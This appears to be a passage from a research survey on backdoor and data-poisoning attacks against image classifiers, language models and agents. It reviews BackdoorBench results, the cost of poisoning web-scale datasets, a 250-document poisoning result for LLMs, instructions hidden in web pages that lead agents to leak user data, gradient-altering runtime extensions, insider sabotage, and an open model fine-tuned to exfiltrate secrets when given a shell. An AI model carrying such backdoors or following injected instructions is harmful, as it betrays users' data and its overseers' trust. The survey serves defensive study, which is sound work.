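Wu and colleagues offer a much broader comparison in BackdoorBench, with 20 attacks, 32 defences and 11,492 evaluations of an attack against a defence. One of their measures, the defence effectiveness rate, is

DER = ½(1 + drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy)

with any negative drop counted as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91% scores 0.94.

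The results do not support a simple ranking of the benchmark's two categories, data poisoning and control over training, by how hard their backdoors are to remove. On a ResNet with 5% of the data poisoned, most defences easily removed BadNets. Blended remained difficult for most defences on all four image datasets. Both attacks need only poisoned data, so a defender who knows only that the attacker did not control training can predict little about how easily a defence will remove the backdoor. The defences also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, the largest of the four datasets, than on the other three.

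The categories differ in more than access, so an average for each is hard to interpret. In Wu and colleagues' classification, five of the seven attacks that appear only under training control use a trigger that varies from image to image, compared with one of the twelve pure poisoning attacks. If the training-controlled attacks survived more defences, their triggers could be the reason. A fairer test would plant the same trigger by both methods, with similar amounts of triggered data and similar success rates, and apply the same detectors.

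BackdoorBench also measures removal more than detection. Fine-tuning a network on clean images may remove a backdoor without revealing that there was one. A detector may also correctly reject a model that nobody can repair. A high DER should reassure a user who wants a safe model, but it does not show that an auditor could have identified the attack.

### Attacks and observers

The table compares what each observer could find. It assumes that the person checking the training run has complete records and independent code, except in federated learning, where participants keep their data private. "Possible" in the last column means detection depends on the trigger and on whether the attacker prepared for the detector.

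| Attack | Observer of the stored data | Observer of the training run | Observer of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-only poisoning | Often finds the poisoned examples, especially with a conspicuous trigger | Replay passes; gradients may look unusual early in training | Possible |
| Gradient matching with a hidden trigger | Has altered examples to examine, but they carry no trigger or false label | Replay passes | Possible |
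| Malicious choice of batches | Finds nothing | Replay passes; a check of the random sampling could expose it | Possible |
| Compromised loss code | Finds nothing | Code review, a trusted graph or replay can expose it | Possible; Neural Cleanse found the ordinary version |
| Gradient added without changing the reported loss | Finds nothing | Code review or replay can expose it; the loss log may look normal | Trigger inversion for image classes does not apply to secrets in a language model |
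| False update in federated learning | Has no access to participants' data | Can compare updates unless secure aggregation hides them; cannot replay them | Possible |
| Edited weights | Finds nothing | Finds a mismatch between the last recorded step and the delivered file | Possible for many edits; some constructions resist every efficient test under cryptographic assumptions |

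## Evidence from real systems on how attainable each kind of access is

In experiments, researchers usually give the attacker whatever access the attack requires. In practice, anyone can publish a web page that may end up in a training set, and anyone can upload a model for others to download. But changing a company's training run usually requires working there or compromising software that the company installs.

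### Public training data

The largest datasets contain billions of samples from the internet, far too many for people to check by hand. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two attacks that guarantee malicious examples will be included in such datasets, and studies how feasible the attacks are on ten popular ones.

One attack targets the many image datasets that are published as lists of links. Cost, privacy and copyright concerns keep publishers from distributing the images themselves, so each user downloads them from the original sites. If one of those sites lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The other attack targets datasets built from periodic snapshots of sites like Wikipedia. The attacker edits a page just before the snapshot, which preserves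 the edit even if a moderator soon reverses it.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. The *Sleeper Agent* attack on ImageNet altered only about 640 images, although these made up a larger share of a much smaller dataset. The $60 estimate covers only the cost of access to the data, and Carlini and colleagues did not use that access to plant a backdoor in a trained model.

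Carlini and colleagues also proposed that a dataset's publisher record a fingerprint of each image, so that the download program can reject any image that has changed, and they supplied patches for the most popular downloader. This check does not help if the image was already malicious when the publisher compiled the list. For snapshots, they proposed that the publisher copy pages in random order or wait until moderators have had time to reverse bad edits.

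*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a backdoor requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size. If the attacker had needed a fixed share, the largest dataset would have required 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. If each document were 1,000 tokens long, 250 of them would make up about 0.004% of the smallest dataset and 0.0001% of the largest.

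This is probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. However, the backdoor in their main experiments only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker. More complicated behaviour might take more documents.

Attackers can also poison training data through AI agents, which are models that use tools such as web browsers. Developers often train a small agent on recordings of a stronger one at work. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in the web pages and tool outputs that the stronger agent encountered. The stronger agent followed them, and the small agent learned from the recordings to do the same when the trigger appeared. With the trigger present, it sent confidential user information to the attacker's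 server more than 80% of the time. The attacker must control a page that the stronger agent visits, but needs no access to the dataset or the training program.

However, the tests used more than a few poisoned recordings. In a test on retail customer service, 200 of about 4,000 recordings contained the attack, and in a test on web browsing, 1,242 of about 54,000 did. The owner of one obscure website could not count on an agent visiting that often. An attacker who sells or donates recordings directly would not depend on such visits, and Boisvert and colleagues found that this route worked too.

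People have manipulated the training data of real systems, but the best-known cases are not backdoors. Goldblum and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016, and attacks on spam filters. An attacker can fill spam with words common in legitimate email, so that a filter trained on it begins to block legitimate email too. Neither attack needs a trigger, and the victim can see the damage. As of 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

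Organisations were nonetheless significantly more afraid of data poisoning than of other attacks on machine learning, according to a 2020 survey of industry practitioners by Kumar and colleagues, which Goldblum and colleagues cite. The survey is evidence of what companies feared at the time, but it is weak evidence of how often attacks happened.

### Training software

An outsider can reach the training program through a package that the victim installs. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites as real precedents the compromises of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, and XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Both show that attackers can get malicious code into software that developers install without much scrutiny. But the paper does not present either as a case of altered training, and the "backdoor" in XZ Utils was a hidden way into computers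 and did not involve a model's behaviour.

Their own attack is a laboratory demonstration of what such code could do to gradients. It targets the runtime, the software that runs a network's calculations on a particular kind of chip. Runtimes accept extensions from other companies because no single developer can support every chip, and some extensions can read and change gradients between backpropagation and the optimiser's step. The attacker also adds a few triggered examples with a hidden mark to the training data. When the malicious extension detects the mark, it enlarges the gradients of those examples and reuses them in later batches. A single poisoned example was enough for an attack success rate above 97% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

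Five malware scanners did not flag the extension. Package signing would not help either, because it confirms who published an extension but not what the extension does to a gradient. A replay check on a different runtime should still reveal the altered gradient.

Rahaman and colleagues argue that an attack like this is useful because ordinary backdoors require poisoning 5% to 10% of the data, while real attackers control less than 0.1% of an open dataset. Souly and colleagues' result with 250 poisoned documents suggests that, at least for language models, attackers need far less than 5% to 10%. The extension makes a very small amount of poison more effective, but it requires the attacker to compromise the victim's software as well as its data, and many attackers could probably succeed by poisoning the data alone.

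### Insiders

Employees may already have the access that outsiders lack. In October 2024, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for interfering with the training of AI models. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said the interference targeted a research project of its commercial technology team and did not affect its large models or online business. It also called rumours about 8,000 graphics processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated", according to *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024). ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that he had tampered with code in June and July 2024, as Shine reported in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*.

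The intern's exact changes are still in dispute. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a commentary on the case, sets out both accounts. The intern says he used a GPT-written program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times in ten days, because that person was taking too much of the group's computing power. He admits breaking the rules but rejects the word "poisoning".

Several former colleagues published a much more serious account in October 2026. They allege that he added noise to a text encoder used in one project and later altered the training software of another, including its optimiser, so that the model moved towards higher loss. In the notation of the update rule, this would mean

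θ ← θ + η∇L

They also allege that he secretly doubled the size of each step while the logs showed normal values, and made data shuffling depend on the current time, so that nobody could reproduce a failed run. iFeng reported on 13 October 2026 that neither ByteDance nor the intern had responded to the new material.

A court of first instance found that the intern had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages, according to a ruling seen by Bloomberg and described in iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The ruling confirms misconduct but not the colleagues' technical allegations. ByteDance has appealed.

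If those allegations are true, this was gradient manipulation in a real training run, but it was sabotage rather than a backdoor attack, since it had no trigger and aimed to make training fail. The "back door" the colleagues describe was a way to send commands to the company's machines.

The case still shows that training access came with the job, at least in this research group. Huxiu points out that the intern was leading a project with more than a thousand GPUs, and that people who run such projects need to log in to training machines and modify libraries. The company's security team was watching for intruders and leaks, not for employees who might damage each other's experiments.

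The case also gives some reason to doubt that people readily notice altered gradients, though this is only one side's account. According to the colleagues, the sabotage began in March 2024 and lasted until the end of July, and for months the team blamed the failures on the random faults that are common in large training runs. The team discovered the sabotage when someone noticed altered PyTorch code on one machine.

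Two other cases show how far insiders' access can extend, though neither involved a backdoor:

- In Beijing, an engineer deleted 89 terabytes of another department's training and development data. His department had been told that it would lose access to those servers, but his old password still worked, and the deletion ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026).
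- A former Google engineer copied more than 500 confidential files, including material on the systems that Google uses to train large models. A judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison for stealing trade secrets, as Mint reported in *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

### Published weights

Someone who publishes a model on a public hub controls its weights and all the training that produced them. The difficulty is persuading other people to download it.

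Some malicious model files contain code that runs as soon as a user loads them. This can happen with pickle, a Python file format that stores instructions as well as numbers. Researchers at JFrog, a software security company, reported finding such files on public hubs in 2024, and *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026), also from JFrog, discusses the problem. These files are ordinary malware. The code attacks the user's computer, and the network inside the file may behave normally. A newer format, safetensors, stores only numbers, which prevents this kind of attack.

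It does not prevent a backdoor, because a backdoor is stored in the model's weights, which are numbers. Haryati and Zychlinski demonstrated this in a laboratory with Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They fine-tuned it to send a secret from the computer to the attacker whenever it had access to a command-line tool, and then to answer the user as usual. That access was the trigger, so a user who tried the model in an ordinary chat window would see nothing wrong. In 20 out of 20 trials, the model sent the secret even when instructed not to.

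The training took about three hours on one Apple M2 Max chip. Haryati and Zychlinski also describe a demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery, in which a trigger phrase made a coding agent steal files. That training cost less than $50. Both models learned their hidden behaviour through fine-tuning. An attacker who trains a model and then gives it away can choose all the training data, so they have little need to falsify gradients, except perhaps to hide the backdoor better.

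Haryati and Zychlinski's claim that no scanner can recognise this behaviour before the trigger appears seems too strong, since they also cite a study of a similar backdoor that its designers could detect by examining the weights. Users cannot rely on further training to remove such a backdoor. When Boisvert and colleagues tested backdoored models that had been fine-tuned on clean data, the attack still worked.

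### Why missing reports are weak evidence

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a gradient-manipulation or trigger-only backdoor in a deployed system, so we can't use them to judge which attack is more common in practice.

Someone may already have planted a backdoor this way without it being noticed or reported. ByteDance's researchers investigated because their training runs kept failing, but a backdoor doesn't cause such failures. Even when the attacker uses it, the victim might mistake the wrong answer for an ordinary error. Companies also have little reason to publicise an attack. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 and confirmed the case only in October, after posts about it had spread on social media.

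Suppose that victims discover and report each attack with probability d, independently of the others. The chance that n attacks produce no public report at all is then

(1 − d)ⁿ

If each successful attack has a 5% chance of being reported, there is about a 60% chance that ten successful attacks would all go unreported. The real reporting rate is unknown, and it may well be lower for gradient manipulation than for data poisoning, because a poisoned dataset often remains available to examine years later, whereas compromised loss code leaves no triggered examples behind. Investigators who found a backdoor in a finished model, without records of its training, might never learn which kind of attack had put it there.
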